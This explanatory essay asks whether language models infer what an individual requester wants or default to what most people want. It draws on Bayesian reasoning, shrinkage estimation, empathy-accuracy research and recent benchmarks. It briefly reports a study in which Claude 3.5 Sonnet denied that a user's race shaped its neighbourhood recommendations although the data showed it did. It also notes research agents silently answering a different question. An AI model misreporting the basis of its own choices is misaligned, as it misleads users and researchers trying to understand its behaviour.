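# Do language models infer what a particular person wants, or what most people would want?

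## What a guess about intent is made of

Intent inference means working out what a person wants from what they say. People do this in every conversation. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to do it too, because requests in ordinary language leave a lot out. A model can fill the gaps with knowledge of what people generally mean by such words and knowledge of the particular person asking.

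Most people who type "Book me the best flight to Denver on Friday" want to get there quickly and without changing planes. But a few are frequent flyers collecting credit towards an airline's elite status, and if the scheme counts flights, the best route for them is the one with two changes. An assistant that books the direct flight will please most travellers, but the booking is little evidence that it inferred what this particular traveller wants. An assistant that books direct flights for everybody would make the same booking as one that worked out that this traveller is in a hurry. The two would differ only when booking for a status collector.

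So ordinary users cannot show whether language models infer what a particular person wants or what most people would want, though unusual users can, at least in principle. The requester is the person whose request the model is answering. The Denver sentence is an underspecified request, meaning that it leaves open something the answer depends on, so several readings fit its words. The default reading is the one a model acts on when it has no information about the requester, here the direct flight. A default usually reflects a population-typical prior, which is the model's expectation, before it has any evidence about the requester, based on what people in general want. The status collector is an atypical user, a requester whose actual want has low probability under such a prior.

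The question also matters to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the ends people want. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with a person H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This aim is known as intent alignment, while value alignment is the aim that an AI acts on human values, whoever is asking. Some people hope to achieve intent alignment without first giving an AI a model of shared human values. Whether they can depends partly on whether a model guesses what someone wants from knowledge of that person or of people in general.

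### Three hypotheses

A model might assume that every requester wants what most people would want. It might infer what the particular requester wants without considering what other people want. Or it might combine the two, in which case the interesting question is how much weight it gives each.

Psychologists who study conversation have worked with the same three options, because speakers face a similar problem when a word means one thing to the community and something slightly different to a particular person. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) compared three artificial listeners. A "complete-pooling" listener combines the evidence from all its partners. A "no-pooling" listener learns about each partner separately and starts from scratch with each new one. A "partial-pooling" listener also learns about each partner separately, but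 it assumes that partners resemble one another, so it gradually adjusts its predictions about new partners as it learns from several others.

Their simulation shows how to distinguish the three kinds of listener. The listener had to work out which of two objects a speaker meant, and it met a new speaker every four rounds. All the speakers used the same word for the same object. The partial-pooling listener began at chance, 50%, and learned quickly, but it fell back nearly to 50% when the second speaker arrived. This was sensible, because one speaker isn't enough to show whether a word is a community habit or a private quirk. By the fourth speaker, it began at about 75%. The complete-pooling listener never fell back, and the no-pooling listener fell back to 50% with every new speaker.

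Hawkins and colleagues then had 92 people, in groups of four, describe abstract figures to each of their three partners in turn. They found that each pair developed its own habits and that habits also gradually carried over from one partner to the next, which is the partial-pooling pattern. This is direct evidence only about people, but a similar test suits language models well. The test keeps the wording of a request the same, changes who makes it, and checks whether the model's guess changes. A model that relies only on the default will guess the same as before. A model that relies only on information about the requester has no basis for a guess until the new person has revealed something. A model that combines the two starts from the default and moves away from it as it gets evidence about the person.

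### Bayes' rule for a request

Probability theory has a standard recipe for mixing an expectation with evidence, and for intent it reads:

P(intent | words, person) ∝ P(words | intent, person) × P(intent | person)

The left side is the probability of a reading of what the person wants, given their words. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how likely this person would have been to choose these words if they wanted that. The last term is the prior, which is how likely this person was to want it before saying anything. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the two terms on the right for every candidate reading, then dividing each product by the total of the products, gives probabilities that add up to 1.

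Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a flight-booking model on this rule. Their example request is "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the expensive one. The customer could have said "the expensive flight" but named the airline instead, so they probably chose the flight for its airline and may well prefer cheap flights when all else is equal. A system that looked only at the chosen flight would miss this and might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The likelihood term takes the wording into account by assuming that speakers choose words both to get the right flight now and to describe what they care about in general.

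To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers, gave one worker in each pair a hidden set of preferences over eight flight features, and collected 2,568 messages over 813 games. Their full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as a description of an action. Because the experimenters drew the hidden preferences at random, knowing what most real travellers like could help very little, and the model had to learn about each user from what that user said. With real requests, there is almost never a guarantee that a model is relying on the user's words rather than on what most people like.

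In the Denver example, suppose the common reading (few stops) has a prior of 0.9 and the rare reading (many stops) has a prior of 0.1. These numbers are made up. If both sorts of traveller are equally likely to type the sentence, its wording doesn't favour either reading, so the prior alone determines the best guess, which is to book a direct flight.

The requester once took a two-stop flight when a direct one was available. Of status collectors, 40% have such a booking in their history, compared with 10% of other travellers, so the booking favours the rare reading by 4 to 1. This changes the odds for the common reading from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, a probability of 9/13, or 0.69. The best single guess is still the direct flight. If the evidence were instead 20 to 1, perhaps because the requester had mentioned being two flights short of gold status, the odds would be 9 to 20 and the probability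 of the common reading would fall to 0.31. The best guess changes when the evidence for the rare reading is stronger than the prior odds of 9 to 1 against it. For a want that only one person in a hundred has, the evidence would have to be stronger than 99 to 1.

This makes errors on atypical users harder to interpret. An assistant that sees the two-stop booking, weighs it correctly and books direct will be wrong for 4 out of every 13 such requesters, all of them status collectors. So an error alone doesn't prove that the assistant ignored the evidence. It would be better proof if the assistant's probability stayed at 0.9 when it should have dropped to 0.69, or if it still booked direct when the evidence was 20 to 1. Experimenters therefore need to know roughly how strong their clues are, vary that strength, and watch for clues that repeat each other. Two independent pieces of 4-to-1 evidence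 multiply to 16 to 1 and lower the probability of the common reading to 0.36, but the outbound and return legs of one trip are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

The error isn't a sign of bad faith either. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano describes an assistant that goes out to buy apples for H, who prefers oranges. He counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to do what H wants, even though it was wrong about H's preference. On his account, an aligned assistant would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask. That decision depends on how much the choice matters to H, how confident the assistant is, and how annoying the question would be. With a probability of 0.69 and a non-refundable ticket, the assistant should probably ask.

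The equal-likelihood assumption may also be wrong, because people with unusual wants often know that their wants are unusual, and many of them will say so. If half of all status collectors would have written "with as many stops as possible", then the plain sentence is 2-to-1 evidence for the common reading and raises its probability from 0.90 to about 0.95. So when a request doesn't mention stops, the assistant has more reason to keep the default. That reason is weaker if people don't expect the assistant to assume the common reading, and they may not expect that of an assistant that has known them for months.

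### Three levels of prior

The term P(intent | person) covers three states of knowledge. The most general is the population-typical prior, an expectation about intent that applies to everyone. A group prior is the same kind of expectation, drawn from a group the requester seems to belong to; a stereotype is a group prior. The most specific is the requester model, which is the language model's information about this one person, as far as it changes the guess beyond what the population and group priors already give.

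Hawkins and colleagues write the top and bottom levels as two linked distributions, one for the community and one for the partner, with the partner's centred on the community's. *From partners to populations (2021)* applies the same structure to word meanings, so the starting expectation about what each partner means by a word depends on a parameter shared by the whole population. In Lin and colleagues' updating rule, the individual level also builds up over time, because what the system believed about a user after the last request becomes its starting point for the next one.

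Information about a person's group can greatly change a guess about what they want. Suppose the Denver request arrives through a website for frequent flyers, where 40% of visitors want extra stops. The common reading starts at 0.6 and is still the best guess. Adding the same two-stop booking, which still favours extra stops by 4 to 1, lowers it to 0.27, so a record that was too weak to change the booking for a member of the general public is now more than strong enough. The group prior can also mislead, though. A visitor who joined the site for its hotel tips and just wants to get to Denver is typical of travellers at large but not of the group, so a system that relies on the group is more likely to misread her than one with no information about her.

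In persona conditioning, a common kind of experiment, researchers give a model a description or history of a person and test whether its output changes to fit that person. If the description reads "a frequent flyer, 52, from Dallas" and the output changes, the model has responded to information about the requester. But it may only have switched from what most people would want to what most people in that group would want. Evidence that it models the individual requester has to come from some way in which that person differs from the group.

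### How much a few observations are worth

Many wants come in degrees, and for these the mixture has a neat formula. Let the quantity be how many dollars a traveller would pay to avoid one stop. The best estimate for a particular traveller is

w × (the traveller's own average) + (1 − w) × (the population average), with w = t²/(t² + s²/n)

Here t² is the variance between people, or how much travellers' true values differ. The variance within a person, s², is how much a single booking scatters around that traveller's true value because of a tight schedule or a sale. The number of bookings on record is n. The weight w runs from 0 (only the default) towards 1 (only the requester). This is called shrinkage because it pulls an estimate about an individual towards the population average.

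The formula follows from the two-level model in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012). In this model, each individual's measured average scatters around a true value, and the true values scatter around a common prediction. That prediction can depend on known characteristics of the individual, in which case it acts as a group prior and the estimate shrinks towards what is typical of people with those characteristics.

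In this example, the population average is $60, t = 50 and s = 100. Roughly one traveller in nine then has a negative value and would rather have the stop, which is close to the one in ten assumed above. Our status collector's past bookings average −$40, as if she would pay $40 for an extra stop.

| Bookings on record (n) | Weight on her own record (w) | Estimate for her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $60 |
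| 1 | 0.2 | $40 |
| 4 | 0.5 | $10 |
| 6 | 0.6 | $0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | −$20 |
| 36 | 0.9 | −$30 |

After four bookings, the system gives her record half the weight and still books her on the direct flight. From the seventh booking on, if her average stays the same, it books her on flights with stops, even though the rule hasn't changed. A researcher who tested the system only after four bookings would wrongly conclude that it uses only the default.

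Lecture notes from the University of Toronto make the same point with radon measurements by county. The estimate for a county with 30 measurements should rely heavily on that county's own data, the estimate for one with 2 should lean on the overall mean, and the estimate for one with none should use only the overall mean. The amount of pooling can also be set directly. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models (2026)* multiplies the pull towards the common mean by a parameter λ. At λ = 0 each group is estimated separately, and λ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian answer. This parameter is useful for thinking about the mixing hypothesis, because a model could mix the two sources in the wrong proportions. A value well above 1 would describe a model that uses personal evidence but gives it far too little weight.

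Shrinkage can make estimates for particular people worse even when it reduces the total error. Morris and Lysy illustrate the method with quality scores for heart surgery at ten New York hospitals in 1992. The data supported a weight of only 31.2% on each hospital's own result, so the best hospital's score fell from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total squared error over the ten hospitals dropped from 10 to about 4.5. But Morris and Lysy stress that the guarantee covers only the total, so the estimates for some hospitals can get worse as long as the others improve by more. They also ask whether hospital administrators would agree to trade one hospital's errors against another's at equal weights.

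In the travel example, with four bookings on record, a system that uses only the traveller's own average has an expected squared error of 2,500 for everyone. Shrinkage halves that to 1,250 on average over the population, and cuts it to 625 for someone exactly at the population average. For a collector whose true value is −$40, it raises the error to 3,125. Anyone more than about $87 from the average, roughly one traveller in twelve, is worse off. The assistant's designer will see an improvement, and so will most users, but the formula can't determine whether the collector should accept a less accurate estimate.

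### Why an average score settles little

Suppose 90% of users are typical. A default-only policy, which always guesses what a typical user would want, is right for every typical user and wrong for every atypical one, so it scores 90%. A second policy uses information about the requester and is right for 85% of typical users and 60% of atypical ones. It scores 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5%. On a leaderboard, the default-only policy would rank 7.5 points higher even though it ignores differences between users.

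The ranking depends on the mix of users in the test. With half typical and half atypical users, the default-only policy would score 50% and the other policy 72.5%. The two tie when 80% of users are typical. A test that samples users in their natural proportions will therefore tend to favor a good default, and a high score on it is compatible with all three hypotheses.

The 82.5% is still a fair criticism of the second policy. A guesser that weighed its evidence correctly would average at least 90% in this population, because it could fall back on the default whenever the evidence was thin. In every thousand requests, the second policy correctly reads 60 atypical users whom the default would misread, but it misreads 135 typical ones. It uses real information about individuals, but departs from the default more often than that information justifies.

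In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) also object to judging models by their successes. A sensible answer may come from understanding what the user meant or from surface cues that usually go with a conventional response, and one can't tell which from the answer alone. They therefore rephrase each prompt by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English, then measure how much of the variation in a model's responses comes from differences in intent and how much from differences in wording. If a model understands intent, its responses should change with the intent and not with the wording. Among five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, the larger ones usually did better on this measure, often by modest amounts.

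That test detects one way of getting intent right for bad reasons, but it can't detect a model that relies on what most people would want. Its definition assigns each prompt a single intent, so it doesn't cover two people who type the same sentence but want different things. A default-only model could get a perfect score by understanding every paraphrase of the Denver request and booking a direct flight each time.

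### Splitting accuracy into its parts

Psychologists met the same problem in the early 1950s when they tried to measure empathy. They usually had a judge predict how another person would fill in a questionnaire, then counted the errors. Lee Cronbach's 1954 technical report *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, which he turned into a journal article in 1955, showed that such a score combines several largely unrelated abilities.

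He uses simple algebra to split each person's answer to each item into four parts: the overall average, that person's general tendency to answer high or low, that item's general tendency to attract high or low answers, and whatever is left over. He splits the judge's predictions the same way, and the squared error then divides into four matching parts. For example, the items could be features of a flight, with travellers rating how much each one matters to them.

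The piece Cronbach called elevation measures whether the judge uses the right part of the rating scale overall. Differential elevation measures whether the judge knows which travellers rate everything high. Stereotype accuracy, which Cronbach also described as accuracy about the "generalized other", measures whether the judge knows that, for travellers in general, a low fare matters more than legroom. With the other three pieces removed, differential accuracy measures whether the judge knows that this traveller cares less about stops than other travellers do.

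A judge could have excellent stereotype accuracy without ever having met the person. In Cronbach's own illustration, eight candidates for a job as interviewers interviewed one another and then predicted one another's reactions. Their predictions of which items would get high ratings correlated at 0.71, on average, with the truth, but their predictions of how individuals differed correlated only weakly. He warned that eight people and eight items proved nothing. The measure of how well a judge told individuals apart also had a reliability across items of just 0.18, which suggests that knowledge of individuals is hard to measure as well as to acquire.

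Cronbach also worked out how much a judge's predictions should vary from person to person. If the predictions correlate r with the truth, and people truly differ with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error is smallest when the predictions have a standard deviation of r × σ. Spreading them more widely increases the error, sometimes beyond the σ² that a judge would get by giving everyone the same average answer. With r = 0.4, for example, a judge who spreads predictions as widely as people really differ has an expected squared error of 1.2σ², which is 20% higher. Cronbach cites a study in which judges predicted strangers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual. Like the 82.5% policy, this is a good reason not to assume that a model that personalises more also understands more.

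Later researchers reduced the four pieces to the two that matter most for this question. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022) explains them with the example of Paige, who has just met Tyler. Normative accuracy is the part of Paige's accuracy that comes from knowing what the average person is like and from Tyler being much like that person. Distinctive accuracy is how well she sees the ways Tyler differs from the average. People generally have less of it, because it takes attention and is hard to achieve by luck.

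*Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, describes a calculation that can be applied to any guesser: subtract the sample's average profile from each person's own. Suppose the average traveller rates a low fare 4.5 out of 5, few stops 4 and legroom 2.5, while the status collector gives 4.5, 1 and 2.5. Her distinctive profile is then 0, −3 and 0. A default-only model predicts the average profile for everyone, so its distinctive profile is 0, 0 and 0 for every requester. However high its normative accuracy, it has no distinctive accuracy. A model that uses information about the requester, alone or combined with the default, should have some.

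Normative accuracy, however, does not prove that a model relied on the default. Tissera and colleagues point out that Paige might have paid close attention and correctly noticed how ordinary Tyler is, and *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* calls the source of normative accuracy unclear for the same reason. The two kinds of accuracy may also trade off. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* starts from the weighted-average model, a theory that predicts that people who try hard to be accurate will gain distinctive accuracy and lose normative accuracy. A language model told to personalise might show the same pattern.

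To separate a requester model from a group prior, we need to subtract the average for the person's group, not just the average for everyone. Suppose Tyler is an accountant and Paige guesses that he is careful with money. If accountants are more careful than most people, she earns some distinctive accuracy relative to the average person, even if she has noticed nothing about Tyler beyond his job. Subtracting the average accountant removes that credit. This matters for digital twins, language models that receive a real person's earlier answers and have to predict that person's new ones. A twin's score can rise because the earlier answers reveal the person's age, politics or schooling, and the twin then predicts what people of that sort usually reply. Only the accuracy that remains after subtracting the group's average is evidence that the model has picked up something about the individual.

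## What models assume when they know nothing about the requester

When a model knows nothing about the requester, it can rely only on the wording of the request and its default assumptions about what people want. Experiments that withhold personal information therefore measure how good those assumptions are. Models also have to rely on them more than they used to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) compared task requests that people sent to chatbots in 2023 and 2025, and the share that left content implicit rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Some of the rise comes from longer conversations, in which earlier messages supply the missing content, but among opening messages alone the share still rose from 32.4% to 44.6%.

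### How often models guess unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured models' default assumptions directly. They chose three jobs a company might give a chatbot: advising on trips, describing products for an online shop and explaining code. For each job they collected 20 requirements a developer might have, such as mentioning visa rules or staying under 500 words. About a third came from prompts already in use. The rest came from GPT-4o, which listed ways such a chatbot could fail and looked for mistakes in weaker models' answers. They kept a GPT-4o suggestion if at least one of three human reviewers thought it important.

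Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. Scripts and a language-model judge checked the answers against all 20. The prompts rotated through the list, so Yang and colleagues could compare how often models met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all now old models. When a prompt left out a requirement, the rate at which the models met it fell by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers count as guessing it.

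The models were best at guessing what nearly everyone wants. They guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as warning about weather that could spoil an activity. The second figure may be too high, because the judge passed any answer to which the condition didn't apply. The models also guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing developer prompts, so they would have done much of what developers asked for without being told.

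Yang and colleagues deliberately looked for requirements that many developers would plausibly share, so the 41.1% is not the rate at which models work out what a particular person privately wants. One requirement was that product descriptions be in English, which is easy to guess when the prompt is in English too. The ten stated requirements may also have hinted at some of the unstated ones. The test barely covers developers with unusual wants, so it can't show how often the default would fail them.

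Models' guesses also change between versions, even when people's wants presumably haven't. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim without being told to. Across several such updates, models became more than 20% worse at meeting 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Rewording the rest of the prompt also changed the results more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. So the default is partly an estimate of what people want and partly habits that differ between model versions.

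A requester can't fix this by stating every requirement, at least with these models. They followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's rate was only 85.0% when the prompt stated 19 requirements.

This experiment doesn't seem to have been rerun on 2026 models, and the nearest newer results measure something slightly different. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests how models respond when someone's preferences leave a decision open, and checks whether the reply has the right content. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, gave an acceptable reply 50.79% of the time, and 94.40% of the time when the instructions spelled out what the reply had to contain. Astra could evidently do the task, and failed mostly because it didn't guess what the checker required. But an automatic checker is an unusual requester, so the gap is weak evidence about how well Astra guesses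 what ordinary people want.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a paper from the company Labelbox, tests more ordinary wants. Its 205 scenarios require an assistant operating a simulated device to respect something the user didn't mention. In one, the user asks it to delete old documents to free up space, but obviously doesn't want to lose active projects or files with no backup. The best of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios.

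That figure would be misleading as a success rate for everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every scenario that all the frontier models in their screening passed. The models could also search the simulated device for clues, so their successes don't come from the prior alone. Two experts checked each scenario and removed expectations peculiar to its author, which makes the test fairer but also excludes atypical users.

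### One reading, again and again

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether models switch between two readings of a request when they get it many times. They gave programming tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, and repeated each request until two programs behaved differently on the test inputs or the budget ran out. By their formula, 59 matching programs in a row are enough for 95% confidence that at most one in 20 further programs would behave differently.

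The models often settled on one reading, and it was often the wrong one. On MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems, this happened on roughly 10% of the original tasks and on more than 50% in some versions deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

In one of the original tasks, the program has to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the task's tests accept only the largest whole number. Most people would probably interpret the task as Claude did. The task's author was in effect an atypical user, and Claude's repeated answers gave no sign that such a user might exist.

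One would expect this from a model that always chooses the most probable reading. If the common reading has a probability of 0.9, choosing it every time is right more often than choosing it nine times in ten. The spread of a model's answers is therefore a poor measure of its uncertainty about intent, because a model that gives the rare reading no probability can produce the same 59 programs as one that gives it a probability of 0.1.

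Models don't all interpret an ambiguous request the same way. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites results from Orchid, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous programming tasks. Two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two programs from different models on 57%. If every model had learned the same idea of what people usually mean, switching models should make little more difference than asking the same model again. So some of what a model treats as the typical reading must be specific to that model.

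The user may never find out that the model made a choice. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied three deep research agents, programs that search for sources and write cited reports. When a question left something out, the agents could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without indicating that information was missing.

### Typical of whom?

A default assumption about what most people want depends on which people are counted. They could be all of humanity, the product's users, or the people who wrote the model's training text. To be right as often as possible, an assistant should base the assumption on the people who send that particular request through that product. This group can differ considerably from humanity as a whole and from the writers of the training text, and outsiders rarely know its makeup.

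In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested which users a model's default answers suit. They had GPT-4o answer questions with no information about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant each answer would be to several kinds of user. For instance, it rated the same explanation of a machine-learning method for users at each level from complete beginner to expert. They used up to 1,000 questions for each user trait, such as expertise.

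GPT-4o's answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They were also better suited to people in Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults than to others. Human raters checked the results for age, culture and income on 25 questions each. Their ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the income finding is tentative.

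Even the firmer findings don't show that the default was wrong for GPT-4o's users. If most of them were Western adults under 60 with a basic grasp of what they were asking about, this default would have pleased the most users, even though it would be a poor one for humanity as a whole.

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions whose best answer depends on a fact about the user. For example, which mobile carriers to recommend as reliable depends on the user's country. The models' answers fitted the user's location 9.8% of the time when they had no information about the user, and 99.7% of the time when the prompt gave the location. So the models could make suitable recommendations for other countries, but without a location, most of their answers defaulted to a Western one.

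The same models did much better on health (74.0%) and age (66.2%) without any information about the user. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A health answer passed if it was safe for someone with the user's condition, so cautious general advice could pass. For location, the judge had to pick the place the answer seemed most tailored to, and general advice isn't tailored to any place. But default answers also work better for health than for location, because cautious health advice is acceptable to nearly everyone, while no mobile carrier serves every country. The 9.8% for location would also change if Okite and colleagues had given their fictional users a different mix of countries.

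The clearest evidence about which population a model assumes comes from questions about law and public services. Wang and Suresh (2026, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*) wrote 60 short prompts that name no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in matching English and Chinese versions. They gave these to four models developed in the United States and three in China, under three sets of instructions. One bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules each answer used. A second annotator labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83%.

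| Developed in | Language of prompt | No added instructions: US rules | No added instructions: Chinese rules | Single answer required: US rules | Single answer required: Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| United States | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| China | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 81.1% | 0.6% |
| China | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 5.6% | 46.1% |

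With no added instructions, most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general, which is reasonable when the prompt doesn't name a country. When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts across all seven models used American rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules.

The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's country. When they had to give one answer in English, models from China chose American rules even more often than American models did. The models treated language as a clue to where the requester lives, so their guess was a prior about speakers of that language rather than one default for everybody. That prior works well for someone in Shanghai who writes in Chinese, but badly for a Chinese speaker in Toronto who needs to know about Canadian unemployment insurance.

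Most people who read Chinese live in China, so for Chinese prompts it makes little difference which population the model assumes. It matters more for English prompts, because most English speakers live outside the United States while, as Wang and Suresh point out, American contexts produce a disproportionate share of English web text. A strong American default in English therefore looks more like a product of that text than an estimate of where English speakers live.

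Still, American rules could be the best single guess. Suppose 30% of the people who ask about unemployment insurance in English live in the United States and no other country accounts for more than 15%. An assistant that has to pick one country should pick the United States, even though it will be wrong for 70% of the people asking. In that case the assistant has the right prior, and the harm comes from committing to the most common reading when that reading is probably wrong.

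### How training favours the majority

Wang and Suresh suggest several causes for the pattern they found, including the make-up of the training text, feedback from human raters, the translated wording and hidden adjustments by the companies. The audit can't separate their effects, but we can work out what pooled feedback would do.

Developers commonly train chat models on comparisons in which raters pick the better of two answers to a request. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores matches the log-odds that a rater will prefer the first. If 90% of raters prefer the answer with the direct flight to Denver, that answer scores higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Developers then train the chat model to give answers that score highly.

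If nothing held it back, the chat model would end up booking the direct flight every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, with a strength β. The best policy under that penalty has

final odds = starting odds × exp(score difference / β)

With even starting odds and β = 1, the model books direct flights at odds of 9 to 1, the same as the raters' split. With β = 0.25, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, so the model's answers almost never reflect the reading of the 10% minority. This would be consistent with the single readings that Richter and Papadakis found, although they didn't test what caused them.

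The raters also differ from the requesters. A rater who doesn't know who sent a request has to imagine somebody, and different raters may imagine different people. Malaviya and colleagues found some sign of this when they had raters compare answers that models wrote without context. Automated raters agreed with one another 8 to 11 percentage points more often once they had details about the requester. Human raters agreed 3 to 5 points more often, but this gain was not statistically significant.

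Pooling doesn't always favour the reading with the most supporters, either. Suppose 45% of raters want American rules, 45% want Chinese rules and 10% want a general explanation, and that raters in the two large groups prefer a general explanation to the other country's rules. The general explanation then beats each country's rules by 55% to 45%, though only 10% of raters rank it first. Pooled ratings could therefore help produce the vague and comparative answers in the jurisdiction audit as well as the confident American ones.

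### Defaults that developers choose

Some of the default is deliberate. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document describing how it wants them to think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to look for the goals and unstated standards behind a request, and to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, so the constitution suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall.

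That advice appears in a discussion of potentially harmful requests, where the best response for the whole range of senders can differ from what most of them want. Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do enormous harm. So Claude should weigh how much each response would help or hurt people, as well as how many people want it.

OpenAI also gives its models written guidance, called the Model Spec. Under this guidance, models should look past the literal wording of a request to the underlying intent. If the request is still unclear, they should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question.

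Anthropic's exercise makes a model's defaults harder to interpret. If Claude applied it to the Denver request, it would give the hurried traveller and the status collector the same reply, even if it could predict accurately how their wants differ. An experimenter who saw only that reply couldn't tell whether Claude had overlooked the collector or had accounted for her and chosen the reply that was best overall for the people who might have sent the request.

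## Whether models form a picture of the particular requester

Researchers often can't tell from a single reply whether a model took account of an unusual requester, but they can add a small hint about who is asking and check whether the reply changes. With open models, they can also search the model's internal state for information about the user.

Models can extract information about a person when asked. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could accurately infer demographic facts about people from essays they had written. For inferring intent, it matters whether models also do this unprompted and whether it changes their guess about what the person wants.

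### Recommendations that change with a hint

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 120,000 constructed requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some of the imaginary users stated their race and asked the chatbot to keep it in mind. Others only hinted at it, by writing in a dialect or mentioning something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. A baseline set of requests contained no hint of the user's race. For each recommended place, Kantharuban and colleagues looked up what share of the people there belonged to the user's race.

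Stating the user's race changed the recommendations a lot, except for White users. Mentioning an organisation or activity associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect alone had little effect, and the difference was often not statistically significant.

The requests also varied in budget, test scores and other preferences, so the racial cue was the only systematic difference between the groups. The shift in recommendations must therefore have come from what the models associate with each group. A user who says "keep in mind, I am Black" may want that shift. But the models would make the same shift for a White student who volunteers for the same organisation, and for a Black student who wants the advice everyone else gets.

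The chatbots gave White users much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, so the default recommendations were already close to those for White users. When other users hinted at their race, the chatbots replaced that default with another generalization, based on the user's racial group.

The chatbots' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable. With no hint about the user's race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that were 12.5% Black on average. When it recommended neighbourhoods to Black users but denied that race had played any part, the average was 17.1%. So researchers can't find out what a model assumes about its user just by asking it.

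A small qualitative study found a similar effect across separate chats. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four political opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, through its memory or its custom instructions. They then asked eight questions about other subjects in new chats. The replies mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when the stored opinions were typical of Republicans, and "democracy" and "global" more often when they were typical of Democrats. The four opinions are information about one person, but using them to infer that person's views on other subjects relies on assumptions about people who share those opinions.

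### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe is a small separate classifier that tries to predict some fact from those numbers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the formula:

scores = W × h + b

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b is a list of constants. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. To build a probe for age, a researcher collects conversations with users of known age, records h at one layer, and adjusts W and b until the correct age group gets the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on new conversations. The language model doesn't change. Researchers like linear probes because they are too simple to compute much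 themselves, whereas a more powerful classifier might work out the user's age by itself.

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used such probes to build a dashboard that displays a chatbot's apparent assumptions about its user, including age, gender and socio-economic status, and lets the user change them. They trained the probes on conversations written by a language model playing various kinds of users.

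However, a high probe score may reflect the text more than the model. A hidden state can't contain more information about the user than the text it came from, and simply counting which words appear might recover the same information. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares each probe score with a floor, which is how well simple inputs predict the same fact without the model. Garg re-tested the claims of four well-known probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that some held up while the text alone largely explained others. If the wording of a conversation predicts a user's age as well as the hidden state does, a high probe score is weak evidence that the chatbot has formed a picture of its user.

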